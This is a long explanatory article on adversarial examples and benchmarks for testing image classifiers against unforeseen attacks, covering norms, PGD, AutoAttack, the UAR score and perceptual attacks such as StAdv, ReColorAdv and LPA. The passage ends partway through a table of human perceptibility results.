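# Threat shift: testing image classifiers against unforeseen attacks, norm-bounded and not

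## Attacks, threat models and what makes an attack unforeseen

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns the wrong label. Researchers usually design a defence against one kind of alteration, and a defence that works against that kind may fail against another. Since 2019, several groups have published test suites that measure this failure by attacking classifiers with alterations they were not trained on.

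The best-known adversarial example is an altered picture of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted the picture's pixel values up or down by .007 on the scale used by GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. That is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the two pictures look the same to a human. GoogLeNet labelled the original a panda with 58% confidence and the altered copy a gibbon with 99%, according to Patterson's teaching slides, *Adversarial Examples*.

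Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a small change can matter because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding the results. An attacker who changes every value by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, changes the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With ε = .007 and an average weight of .01, the score changes by more than 10, although no single value changes visibly. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect because it mostly cancels out in the sum. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

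### Norms, budgets and the threat model

To compare attacks, researchers need a number for the size of an alteration. Write δ for the list of differences between the original and the altered picture, one entry per pixel value. Three norms, or measures of length, are common:

- the L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the entries, ignoring their signs;
- the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared entries;
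- the L∞ norm is the size of the largest single entry.

Here they are for two alterations of a toy picture with only four pixel values.

| Alteration δ | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4, 0, 0) | 3 + 4 = 7 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 4 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 | √(4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 4 | 2 |

The concentrated change in the upper row is the smaller of the two by L1 and the larger by L2 and L∞.

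The budget, written ε, is the largest change an attack may make. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses the usual values from the literature. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, is 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2. For ImageNet it is 4/255 in L∞.

Each CIFAR-10 budget allows changes that the other forbids. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Changing every value by the L∞ limit of 8/255 produces an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. An attacker who uses the whole L2 budget on one value can change it by about 127 levels out of 255, roughly 16 times the L∞ limit. A classifier that withstood every change within one budget could therefore still fail within the other.

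A norm and a budget ε together fix a threat model. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines it as the set of all valid images z whose distance from the original image x is at most ε. The threat model doesn't include the procedure for finding a harmful image in that set, so two quite different search procedures can share one. Researchers normally try to keep the set small enough that every image in it has the same true label as x. If a panda is altered until it really looks like a gibbon, a classifier that labels it a gibbon has not made an error.

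The distance need not be an Lp norm of the pixel difference. Lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, mention small rotations, displaced pixels, and images that produce similar activations inside a neural network. Rotating a photograph of an animal by a few degrees changes many pixel values a great deal, so the difference has a large norm, but a person still sees the same animal. An attack is norm-bounded if it limits an Lp norm of the pixel difference, and non-norm-bounded if it limits something else, such as pixel displacement, colour mapping or perceptual distance.

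### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Finding a harmful image inside the set is a search problem. The attacker wants to raise the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less weight to the correct label. If the attacker knows the network completely (white-box access), calculus supplies the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of size ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and corrects course after each. For an L∞ budget it runs as follows:

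1. Start from the original image, or from a random point inside the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step, up or down, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring any value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the limit, and keep all values within the valid range for an image.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

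Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 on the 0–255 scale, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, but the correction, which is the "projection" in the name, returns it to 108. Under an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole change instead. With a budget of 2.5, a change of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (1.5, 2).

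The same search also serves the defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over z in S(x) of L(θ, z, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, x for a training image, y for its correct label, S(x) for the threat model around x, and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the image in S(x) with the highest loss. The outer minimum is training, which looks for the weights that make the loss on these worst images as low as possible. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each image in a batch against the current weights, updates the weights on the altered images with their original labels, and repeats with the next batch. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies updating on the worst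 image when the functions involved are smooth. Neural networks do not quite meet its conditions, and PGD finds the worst image only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

On CIFAR-10 they trained with a budget of 8 levels out of 255, using seven PGD steps of size 2. The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a twenty-step PGD attack with the same budget. With ordinary training, the wide version of their architecture classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly, so training for resistance somewhat reduced accuracy on those images.

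If such training makes the inner loss small for every image in S(x), then no image in S(x) fools the network, whatever method an attacker uses to look for one. Training only approximates this guarantee, which does not cover images outside S(x). Mądry and colleagues observed this limit in tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their network, trained with an L∞ budget of 0.3, stayed accurate against attacks within that budget, but its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger budgets.

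### Robust accuracy and the single-threat standard

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly for every picture in the threat model. Croce and colleagues note that, for Lp budgets, computing this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Evaluators therefore run an attack and report the share of images still classified correctly after it. From here on, "robust accuracy" means this measured share, for a given attack at a given budget. It can overstate the ideal figure but not understate it, since an attack may miss a harmful image that exists. At the same budget, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, falling as the search improved.

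PGD can miss many adversarial examples. Croce and Hein traced its failures partly to the fixed step size and partly to the usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. They showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant changes none of its decisions, but it restored the gradient, and PGD then gave a far more accurate estimate of how weak the defence was.

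Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that does not change when the outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that queries the classifier without using gradients, so a defence that only spoils gradients does not stop it. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the drop exceeded 10%.

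Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack the standard evaluation for the Lp leaderboards of RobustBench, which also assume full white-box access. RobustBench deliberately tests each classifier under the threat model it was trained for, so a network trained for L∞ changes of 8/255 is tested on L∞ changes of 8/255. In reviewing DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, Croce and colleagues repeated a critic's complaint that it tested classifiers under threat models they had not been trained for. They also faulted DEEPSEC for reporting average performance over several attacks instead of the worst case. The suites for unforeseen attacks test classifiers under unfamiliar threat models on purpose, and several of them also report averages over attacks.

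It is arguably fair to test a defence under the threat model it was designed for. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, regard such testing as severely limited, because conditions in use will differ from those in training.

### Threat shift and the attacks left out

Li and colleagues distinguish two ways that test conditions can differ from training. In a dataset shift, the images change but the attack stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on clear photographs with L∞ changes of 8/255 is tested on foggy photographs with L∞ changes of the same size. In a threat shift, the images come from the same source, but the threat model differs from the one used in training. The attacker might raise the L∞ budget to 12/255, switch to the L2 norm, or bend the image instead of adding noise to it.

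An attack is unforeseen when its threat model played no part in the classifier's training. A new algorithm alone does not make an attack unforeseen. If training used PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255, AutoAttack at the same norm and budget is still a seen attack, because it searches the same set of images more thoroughly. PGD at 12/255 is unforeseen, even though training used the same algorithm.

Evaluators keep some attacks out of training because a defender in the real world cannot list every future attack. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) does not allow defences evaluated on its benchmark, ImageNet-UA, to make use of the test attacks. According to the paper, for example, online advertisers use perturbed pixels to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

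The work they cite, *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018), is more cautious. The arms race it described as already under way was over the code of web pages. Facebook kept rewriting the markup behind its "Sponsored" caption so that the blocker uBlock would not find it. The researchers made the perturbed ads themselves to show what might follow once blockers judged pages by their appearance. They defeated all seven visual detectors they attacked.

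The demonstration still supports the argument, and one case fits it closely. One of the detectors recognised the AdChoices logo, a mark that many ad networks place on their ads, by average hashing, which shrinks an image and records which pixels are brighter than the mean. Small norm-bounded noise hardly affects the resulting hash. Tramèr and colleagues evaded the detector by adding up to three transparent rows and columns to the logo, which left its appearance on the page unchanged. A developer who had tested the detector only against small Lp changes would have judged it safe. Tramèr and colleagues consider retraining on each new attack a poor defence, because it takes far more work than creating a new perturbation and is unlikely to carry over to the next one.

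A published suite can only imitate this situation, because anyone could train on its attacks. They count as unforeseen only if the defender agrees not to use them for training.

Once a classifier has faced several such attacks, the evaluator has several robust accuracies and usually wants one number. Three summaries recur in the literature:

- The plain mean is the unweighted average of robust accuracy over all attacks in the suite.
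- Worst-attack accuracy is the lowest robust accuracy over those attacks.
- Union accuracy is the share of images that survive every attack in the suite.

Suppose a classifier labels ten test images correctly before any attack. One attack fools it on images 1 to 4 and another on images 4 to 8, leaving robust accuracies of 60% and 50%. The plain mean is 55% and worst-attack accuracy is 50%. The classifier labels only images 9 and 10 correctly under both attacks, so union accuracy is 20%. Union accuracy cannot exceed worst-attack accuracy, because an image classified correctly under every attack is also classified correctly under the most damaging one. AutoAttack's score is a union accuracy over its four attacks, all within a single threat model. Kaufmann et al. and Li et al. use attacks from different threat models and report the plain mean.

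## Unforeseen Attack Robustness (2019): scoring a model against one trained on the attack

The paper by Kaufmann and colleagues began as a different benchmark. The August 2019 version, by Daniel Kang, Yi Sun, Dan Hendrycks, Tom Brown and Jacob Steinhardt, introduced a score called Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR). OpenAI announced that version the same month. The 2023 version, which introduced ImageNet-UA, kept the title but replaced the score and many of the attacks. *Position* (2024) uses "UAR" more broadly, for the general problem of withstanding unforeseen attacks.

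### The same ε at different strengths

The score addresses the problem that the same ε allows different amounts of change under different attacks. In a 224 by 224 color image with values from 0 to 255, an L∞ attack with ε = 8 can change every value by up to eight levels. Under L2, the same ε spread evenly over all 150,528 values changes each by only about 0.02 of a level, which is negligible. In an attack that bends the image, ε = 8 might mean a shift of eight pixels. A classifier's 70% accuracy at ε = 8 would therefore indicate a quite different degree of robustness in each of the three tests.

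Giving each attack its own budget helps only if the budgets are comparable. In May, the same five researchers released a shorter study, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), in which they ran five types of attack at six or seven sizes each. When they deliberately picked mismatched ranges from these results, the L1 and elastic attacks appeared stronger than in the full data. In August, they found that a narrow range could even reverse a conclusion. Depending on the sizes tested, training against L∞ attacks appeared to either help or hurt robustness to L2 attacks.

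### Ten attacks

The August version uses ten attacks, each with its own measure of size:

- The L∞ and L2 attacks use PGD to change pixel values within a norm budget.
- The L1 attack uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, because projecting onto an L1 budget is awkward. Each round pushes the pixel values with the largest gradients to the end of their range until the budget runs out, then blends the result with earlier rounds.
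- Three JPEG attacks alter the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression computes from an image. They limit the L∞, L2 or L1 norm of the change in those coefficients.
- Elastic warps the picture by moving pixels along a smoothed field of displacements. Its ε limits the displacements before smoothing.
- Fog covers the picture with synthetic fog, using gradients to choose numbers that a fog generator would normally draw at random.
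- Gabor adds a texture called Gabor noise, and the attacker optimises the sparse pattern of points from which the texture grows.
- Snow adds snowflakes and optimises the brightness of each one.

Only the first three attacks are norm-bounded, since the JPEG attacks apply their norms to coefficients rather than pixels. The JPEG, Fog, Gabor and Snow attacks were new.

All ten attacks are targeted. The attacker picks one wrong label at random and tries to make the classifier return it. This is harder than causing just any error, so the accuracies in the paper are probably higher than they would be under untargeted attacks of the same size.

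### Calibrating the sizes

To compare attacks, Kang and colleagues needed a measure of strength that did not depend on each attack's units. An undefended classifier is a poor measuring instrument because it fails too easily. As OpenAI's account explains, an attack with a large budget uses all of it only against a strong defence. The researchers therefore measured each attack against classifiers trained to resist it. Most of this work used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The calibration ran as follows:

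1. Find a size so small that a classifier trained on the attack is almost as accurate under it as an ordinary classifier is on unaltered pictures.
2. Double the size repeatedly and train a new classifier each time. Stop when accuracy under attack falls below 25%, or when people can no longer recognise the pictures.
3. For each size, record the best accuracy that any classifier trained on that attack achieves. This is the adversarial training accuracy, or ATA.
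4. Keep the six sizes whose ATA values are closest in total to those of the L∞ attack at ε = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

Step 4 can skip sizes. For Gabor, it kept 6.25, 12.5 and 25, then skipped to 400. The table gives the ATA in per cent for six of the attacks, with the size in brackets.

| Attack | 1st size | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 84.6 (1) | 82.1 (2) | 76.2 (4) | 66.9 (8) | 40.1 (16) | 12.9 (32) | 60.5 |
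| L2 | 85.0 (150) | 83.5 (300) | 79.6 (600) | 72.6 (1,200) | 59.1 (2,400) | 19.9 (4,800) | 66.6 |
| L∞-JPEG | 85.0 (0.0625) | 83.2 (0.125) | 79.3 (0.25) | 72.8 (0.5) | 34.8 (1) | 1.1 (2) | 59.4 |
| Elastic | 85.9 (0.25) | 83.2 (0.5) | 78.1 (2) | 75.6 (4) | 57.0 (8) | 22.5 (16) | 67.1 |
| Fog | 85.8 (128) | 83.8 (256) | 79.0 (512) | 68.4 (2,048) | 67.9 (4,096) | 64.7 (8,192) | 74.9 |
| Gabor | 84.0 (6.25) | 79.8 (12.5) | 79.8 (25) | 66.2 (400) | 44.7 (800) | 14.6 (1,600) | 61.5 |

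The match is good for the small sizes but poor for the large ones. At the sixth size, ATA ranges from 1.1% for L∞-JPEG, which is close to total failure, to 64.7% for Fog, which makes it only a moderate test. Making the fog four times larger, from 2,048 to 8,192, lowers a trained classifier's accuracy by less than four points. Since Fog never came near the 25% limit, the stopping rule implies that the search ended because the pictures were becoming unrecognisable.

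### The UAR formula

Dividing by the ATA values corrects for part of this mismatch. For a classifier M and an attack A at sizes ε₁ to ε₆:

UAR(A, M) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

Acc is the robust accuracy of M at the given size. Suppose a classifier scores 80, 70, 50, 25, 10 and 5% at the six sizes of Fog, and the same at the six sizes of L∞-JPEG. Its accuracies add up to 240 for each attack. The ATA values in the table add up to 449.6 for Fog and 356.2 for L∞-JPEG, so its UAR is 53 against Fog and 67 against L∞-JPEG. Its UAR is lower against Fog because classifiers trained on Fog reach higher accuracy against Fog than classifiers trained on L∞-JPEG reach against L∞-JPEG.

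A score near 100 means that the classifier does about as well as if its designers had known the attack in advance. Even a classifier trained on the attack may score below 100, because the ATA at each of the six sizes comes from whichever trained classifier did best at that size, and different classifiers may be best at different sizes.

The formula divides one sum by another, so the small sizes affect the score most. The first three sizes of L∞-JPEG contribute 247.5 of the 356.2 points in the denominator, so a classifier that matched the ATA at those sizes and got every picture wrong at the other three would still score 69. The sixth size contributes only 1.1 points.

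UAR gives a classifier one score per attack, and mUAR is the average of those scores over several attacks. The example classifier's mUAR over Fog and L∞-JPEG is 60.

### Which training carried over

Kang and colleagues tested 87 adversarially trained classifiers against 87 combinations of attack and size. A classifier trained on any one attack had low UAR against several others. In the extreme case, only classifiers trained on fog scored high against it.

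Training on one attack sometimes made a classifier less accurate against another. Training against small L∞ changes improved accuracy under both L∞ and L1 attacks. As the changes used in training grew larger, accuracy under L1 fell, while accuracy under L∞ stayed about the same. Both attacks are norm-bounded, so this harm can occur within a single family of attacks. The May study found that training on Elastic at ε ≥ 4 generally raised accuracy against Elastic attacks of the same size and lowered it against all the other attacks tested.

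Training on L2 attacks carried over to other attack types better than training on L∞ attacks. In May, Kang and colleagues compared classifiers trained on L2 attacks of sizes 300 to 4,800 with classifiers trained on L∞ attacks of sizes 1 to 16. The L2-trained classifiers were slightly less accurate under L∞ attacks but more accurate under every other type. This held at every size where L∞ training was useful, so the result does not depend on how L2 sizes are matched to L∞ sizes.

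The researchers also examined which attacks give an evaluator new information. They correlated the UAR scores for each pair of attacks across classifiers trained on neither. Scores against the three norm-bounded attacks correlated with one another, so testing a defence on all three adds little to testing it on one. Scores against Fog, Gabor and Snow also correlated, although these attacks look nothing alike. Elastic and Fog had little correlation with each other or with the norm-bounded attacks. Kang and colleagues therefore recommended L1, L2-JPEG, Elastic and Fog as a starting set.

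That recommendation has limited evidence behind it, since each correlation comes from only seven classifiers. At that sample size, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The high correlations may well be real, but seven classifiers are too few to rank the moderate ones reliably.

As a remedy, Kang and colleagues tried training on two attacks at once. At each step, they attacked the image both ways and trained on whichever version had the higher loss. Combining L∞ with L2 worked reasonably well and scored slightly higher against L1 than training on L2 alone. The other pairs failed at large sizes, even against the attacks used in training. The table gives accuracy on held-out images for two runs that differ only in their random starting point.

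| Training | Accuracy under L∞ | Accuracy under the other attack |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ (ε = 8) alone | 74% | – |
| Elastic (ε = 4) alone | – | 76% |
| L∞ and Elastic, first run | 35% | 74% |
| L∞ and Elastic, second run | 47% | 44% |
| L∞ (ε = 16) alone | 63% | – |
| L1 (ε = 612,000) alone | – | 59% |
| L∞ and L1, first run | 22% | 16% |
| L∞ and L1, second run | 16% | 24% |

The jointly trained classifiers were 86 to 90% accurate under both attacks on the training pictures, but this resistance did not generalize to new pictures. A larger network, ResNet-101, did only slightly better. The problem did not occur at small attack sizes, so the result counts against joint training only at high strength.

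Random damage was no substitute for these tests. Kang and colleagues ran their classifiers on a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with ordinary fog, blur, compression and similar faults. Adversarial training with small attacks usually raised average accuracy there, while training with large ones often lowered it. Training with stronger JPEG attacks improved resistance to those attacks but reduced accuracy on ordinary JPEG compression, though accuracy stayed above that of a normally trained classifier. Almost every adversarially trained classifier did worse than the normally trained one on ordinary fog, brightness and contrast changes. The researchers explain that training with large attacks lowers accuracy on clean pictures, and that mild damage is too easy a test for the added robustness to make up the loss.

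All these accuracies may be too high. Kang and colleagues were not confident that PGD came close to the worst case for Elastic, Fog, Gabor or Snow. They also cited a classifier trained against L∞ attacks that had seemed robust to L2 attacks until other researchers ran a million PGD steps against it. Their own evaluations used 200 steps. Using 50 steps instead changed the results little, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out failures that appear only after far more steps. If such failures are common, even less robustness transfers between attacks than the paper reports.

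### What the division costs

Computing a UAR score for a new attack requires first training classifiers on it. On ImageNet-100, one evaluation took an hour on a single V100 graphics processor, while one adversarial training run took at least 192 processor-hours. Training one classifier at each of six distortion sizes would therefore take more than 1,150 processor-hours. Kang, Sun and colleagues released the calibrated sizes, the ATA values and the trained classifiers in *advex-uar*, their public code repository, so a researcher testing a new defence against the existing attacks needs only six evaluations per attack.

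On CIFAR-10, the team had difficulty training against larger L1 and L2 attacks and left those runs out. They also published no calibration for L2-JPEG on that dataset because their first experiments had covered too small a range.

Any weakness in the reference classifiers also inflates the score. If a better training method raised every ATA value for an attack by a tenth, an unchanged classifier's UAR would drop from 66 to 60. Kang and colleagues recommended keeping their published ATA values fixed, even for defences built on other networks, so that scores stay comparable. As a result, a defence built on a better network can score higher because of the network alone.

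Ecosyste.ms' *ddkang/advex-uar issues and pull requests* lists an open user report that the robustness of the released classifiers does not match the paper, and another that the Elastic sizes for CIFAR-10 seem too large. Neither has been confirmed, but the second is easy to understand, because the largest CIFAR-10 size allows displacements, before smoothing, of 8 pixels in an image 32 pixels wide. That is 25% of the width, compared with about 7% for the largest Elastic size on ImageNet-100.

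Most later suites, including the 2023 rebuild and OODRobustBench, dropped the division. MultiRobustBench, also from 2023, uses a normalised score again, called the competitiveness ratio.

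## The perceptual adversarial training study (2021): spatial, colour and perceptual attacks

Kang and colleagues had trained classifiers against two attacks at once, but at high strength these classifiers often failed against either. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (ICLR 2021), Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) aimed to cover a much wider set, consisting of every altered image that a person could not tell from the original. Nobody can compute that set, so they approximated it with LPIPS, a distance calculated from a neural network's internal activations.

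To find out whether perceptual adversarial training carried over to other attacks, the 2021 study tested its classifiers with L∞ and L2 attacks, Kang and colleagues' L∞-JPEG attack, a spatial attack called StAdv and a colour attack called ReColorAdv. It also introduced two attacks, PPGD and LPA. Later test suites, including OODRobustBench, reuse several of these attacks.

### StAdv: moving the pixels

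*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced StAdv, an attack that alters the geometry of a picture. For each pixel in the new picture, the attacker chooses two numbers, Δu and Δv, which give the horizontal and vertical distance to a point in the original. The pixel takes its colour from that point. Together these displacements form a flow field. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so the attacker chooses 2,048 numbers.

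The point usually falls between pixels, so the attack averages the four nearest ones, giving more weight to the closer ones. Suppose a pixel with a value of 40 lies just to the left of one with a value of 200, and the displacement is a quarter of a pixel to the right. The new value is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 200 = 80. This small displacement changes the value by 40 levels, five times the usual L∞ limit for CIFAR-10. On a plain background it would change nothing. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) describes such attacks as strong at object boundaries and weak in flat areas.

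The averaged value varies smoothly enough with the displacements for the attacker to use gradients. Xiao and colleagues minimised the sum

L_adv + τ × L_flow

L_adv falls as the classifier's output moves towards the attacker's chosen wrong label. L_flow sums the difference between the displacements of neighbouring pixels p and q, √((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²), over all such pairs. It therefore increases when neighbouring pixels move differently, but stays at zero when the whole picture shifts sideways. The weight τ was 0.05 in the main experiments.

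The altered images looked natural. In a test, 93 online workers saw originals next to their altered copies, each pair for two seconds, and picked the altered copy as the more realistic one in 47% of 2,740 judgments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

L_flow is a penalty, so it sets no firm limit on how far pixels can move. For CIFAR-10, Jordan and colleagues added a limit of 1.6 pixels in either direction, which is 0.05 of the image's width. Laidlaw and colleagues give StAdv budgets such as 0.05 without naming a unit, but these may also be fractions of the width.

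### ReColorAdv: one function for every colour

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduced ReColorAdv. The attacker chooses one function that maps colours to colours and applies it to every pixel, so pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour. The function might turn every red pixel light red. Because outlines and shading survive, the attack can change each pixel more than added noise could before a viewer notices.

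The standard version works in CIELUV, a colour space in which L stands for brightness and U and V together describe hue and colourfulness. Equal distances in CIELUV correspond roughly to equal differences in appearance, unlike distances between the red, green and blue values in an image file. The attack first rescales the three channels to the range 0 to 1 using L/100, (U + 100)/200 and (V + 100)/200. It then lays a grid of 16 × 32 × 32 points over this space and chooses a new colour for each of the 16,384 points. Colours between grid points move by a weighted average of the movements at the eight surrounding points.

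The constraint applies to each channel separately. If c is a colour on the grid, then

|f(c)ᵢ − cᵢ| < εᵢ for i = 1, 2, 3, with ε₁ = ε₂ = ε₃ = 0.06

The other colours move by averages of these movements, so the same limit applies to them. The limit resembles an L∞ budget in a different colour space, so calling the attack non-norm-bounded is debatable. A penalty with a weight of 0.05 also discourages neighbouring grid points from moving in different directions, so if green gets lighter, for example, yellow-green should too.

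Laidlaw and Feizi write that the limit of 0.06 allows a change of at most 6 in L and 3 in U and V, but their scaling formula gives 12 for U and V. If the code follows the formula, the attack can change hue and colourfulness four times as much as they state.

They also proved that applying two attacks in succession can produce images that neither can produce alone. Suppose two grey pixels have values of 0.8 and 0.5. Darkening both by 10% gives 0.72 and 0.45, and adding 0.03 to the first gives 0.75 and 0.45. An attack limited to changes of 0.03 per pixel cannot lower the second pixel by 0.05, and uniform darkening cannot produce this pair of values.

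Laidlaw and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against L∞ changes with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was 53.6% under L∞, 59.2% under ReColorAdv and 26.6% under StAdv, but only 5.7% when the attacker combined all three. A classifier that withstands every attack in a suite can therefore fail against a mixture of them. The researchers used this gap to argue for training on a wider set of attacks.

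### The LPIPS distance

LPIPS stands for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, found that comparing the activations inside a trained network predicts human judgments of similarity much better than older formulas do. Laidlaw and colleagues compute the distance between two images as follows:

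1. Run both images through a network g and record the activations at several layers. Each layer is a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position.
2. Scale every list to a length of 1.
3. Divide the lists in layer l by √(w_l h_l), where w_l and h_l are the layer's width and height. This stops large layers from dominating.
4. Join all the lists into one long list, φ(x), and take the L2 distance between the two images' lists.

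In symbols, where ĝ_l(x) stands for the scaled activations of layer l and K for the number of layers:

φ(x) = (ĝ₁(x)/√(w₁h₁), …, ĝ_K(x)/√(w_K h_K))

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Suppose a network has one layer with a single position, and the activations there are (3, 4) for one image and (4, 3) for another. After scaling, they are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so the distance is about 0.28. Activations of (3, 4) and (6, 8) would have a distance of 0, because scaling removes overall strength. The original LPIPS also multiplies the activations by weights learned from human judgments, but Laidlaw and colleagues left these weights out.

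The study mostly used five layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The activations are never negative, so two scaled lists of them can be at most 90 degrees apart, and the distance cannot exceed √10, or about 3.2. The usual test budget was 0.5, which lets each list turn by about 13 degrees if the change is spread evenly over all layers and positions.

### PPGD and LPA

Both perceptual attacks look for the most damaging image within an LPIPS distance ε of the original. They measure damage by the margin loss:

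L(f(x), y) = max over i ≠ y of [z_i(x) − z_y(x)]

Here y is the correct label and z_i(x) is the classifier's raw output for label i. If the correct label gets 5 and the best wrong label gets 3, the loss is −2. The classifier is wrong when the loss is above zero.

An attack is self-bounded if the classifier under attack also supplies the activations for LPIPS, and externally bounded if another network supplies them. The same self-bounded budget represents a different distance for each classifier, so Laidlaw and colleagues used attacks bounded by AlexNet for their main tests.

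PPGD, or Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent, adapts PGD to this distance. In ordinary PGD, the best small step follows directly from the gradient. With LPIPS, the attacker must also consider how far each pixel change moves the activations, which a matrix J records. The best step of LPIPS length η is

δ* = η (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L / ‖(J⁺)ᵀ∇L‖₂

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and J⁺ the pseudoinverse of J. Suppose two pixels have the same effect on the loss, but the first moves the activations twice as far as the second. The formula then changes the second pixel four times as much as the first, since it does the same damage at a lower cost in LPIPS.

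For a 224 by 224 colour image, JᵀJ is a 150,528 by 150,528 matrix, far too large to invert. PPGD approximates the answer with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which only requires multiplying the matrix by vectors. If the new image exceeds the budget, a version of Newton's method brings it back within the limit, usually in two or three steps.

LPA, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, permits violations of the budget during the search but charges for them. It maximises

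L(f(x̃), y) − λ max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

where x̃ is the altered image. The second term is zero inside the budget and grows in proportion to the excess outside it. LPA starts with λ = 0.01 and runs gradient steps that shrink from an LPIPS length of ε to a tenth of that. If the image ends up outside the budget, the attack multiplies λ by 10 and continues, for five rounds in all. It then projects any image that is still outside.

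### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues with a different threat model, which includes all images within an LPIPS distance ε of the training image. Running the full LPA on every training image would take too long, so Laidlaw and colleagues wrote Fast-LPA, which makes a single pass of ten steps while λ rises from 1 to 10. It has no final projection, so some training images exceed the ε bound. In self-bounded PAT, the classifier being trained also defines the distance, which changes as the network learns. AlexNet-bounded PAT uses a fixed AlexNet to define the distance.

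PAT attacks only pictures the classifier already labels correctly. This protects accuracy on unaltered pictures but makes the classifier somewhat less robust. When Laidlaw and colleagues attacked every picture on CIFAR-10, union accuracy rose from 21.9% to 26.8%, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 82.4% to 74.5%.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness: Defense Against Unseen Threat Models* claims that PAT generalises to attacks absent from its training because most known types of imperceptible change lie almost entirely within the set it covers. That claim depends on whether LPIPS, the distance measure that defines this set, matches what people see.

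### What people noticed

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers saw two pictures for one second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and judged whether they were the same or different. One was an ImageNet-100 photograph and the other was an attacked copy, made against a classifier trained to resist that attack. An attack's perceptibility is the share of these pairs that workers called different. Workers also saw identical pairs as a check, and called 4.1% of them different.

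The study covered seven attacks at three budgets each, with about 1,000 judgments per combination, which makes about 21,000 in total. Laidlaw and colleagues' slides also give 21,000, but the paper gives 14,000. The table shows the budgets, with perceptibility in brackets. L∞ and L2 budgets are on the 0–255 scale.

| Attack | Small | Medium | Large | Budget for CIFAR-10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
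| L∞ | 2 (7%) | 4 (11%) | 8 (39%) | 8 |
| L2 | 600 (8%) | 1,200 (12%) | 2,400 (51%) | 255 |
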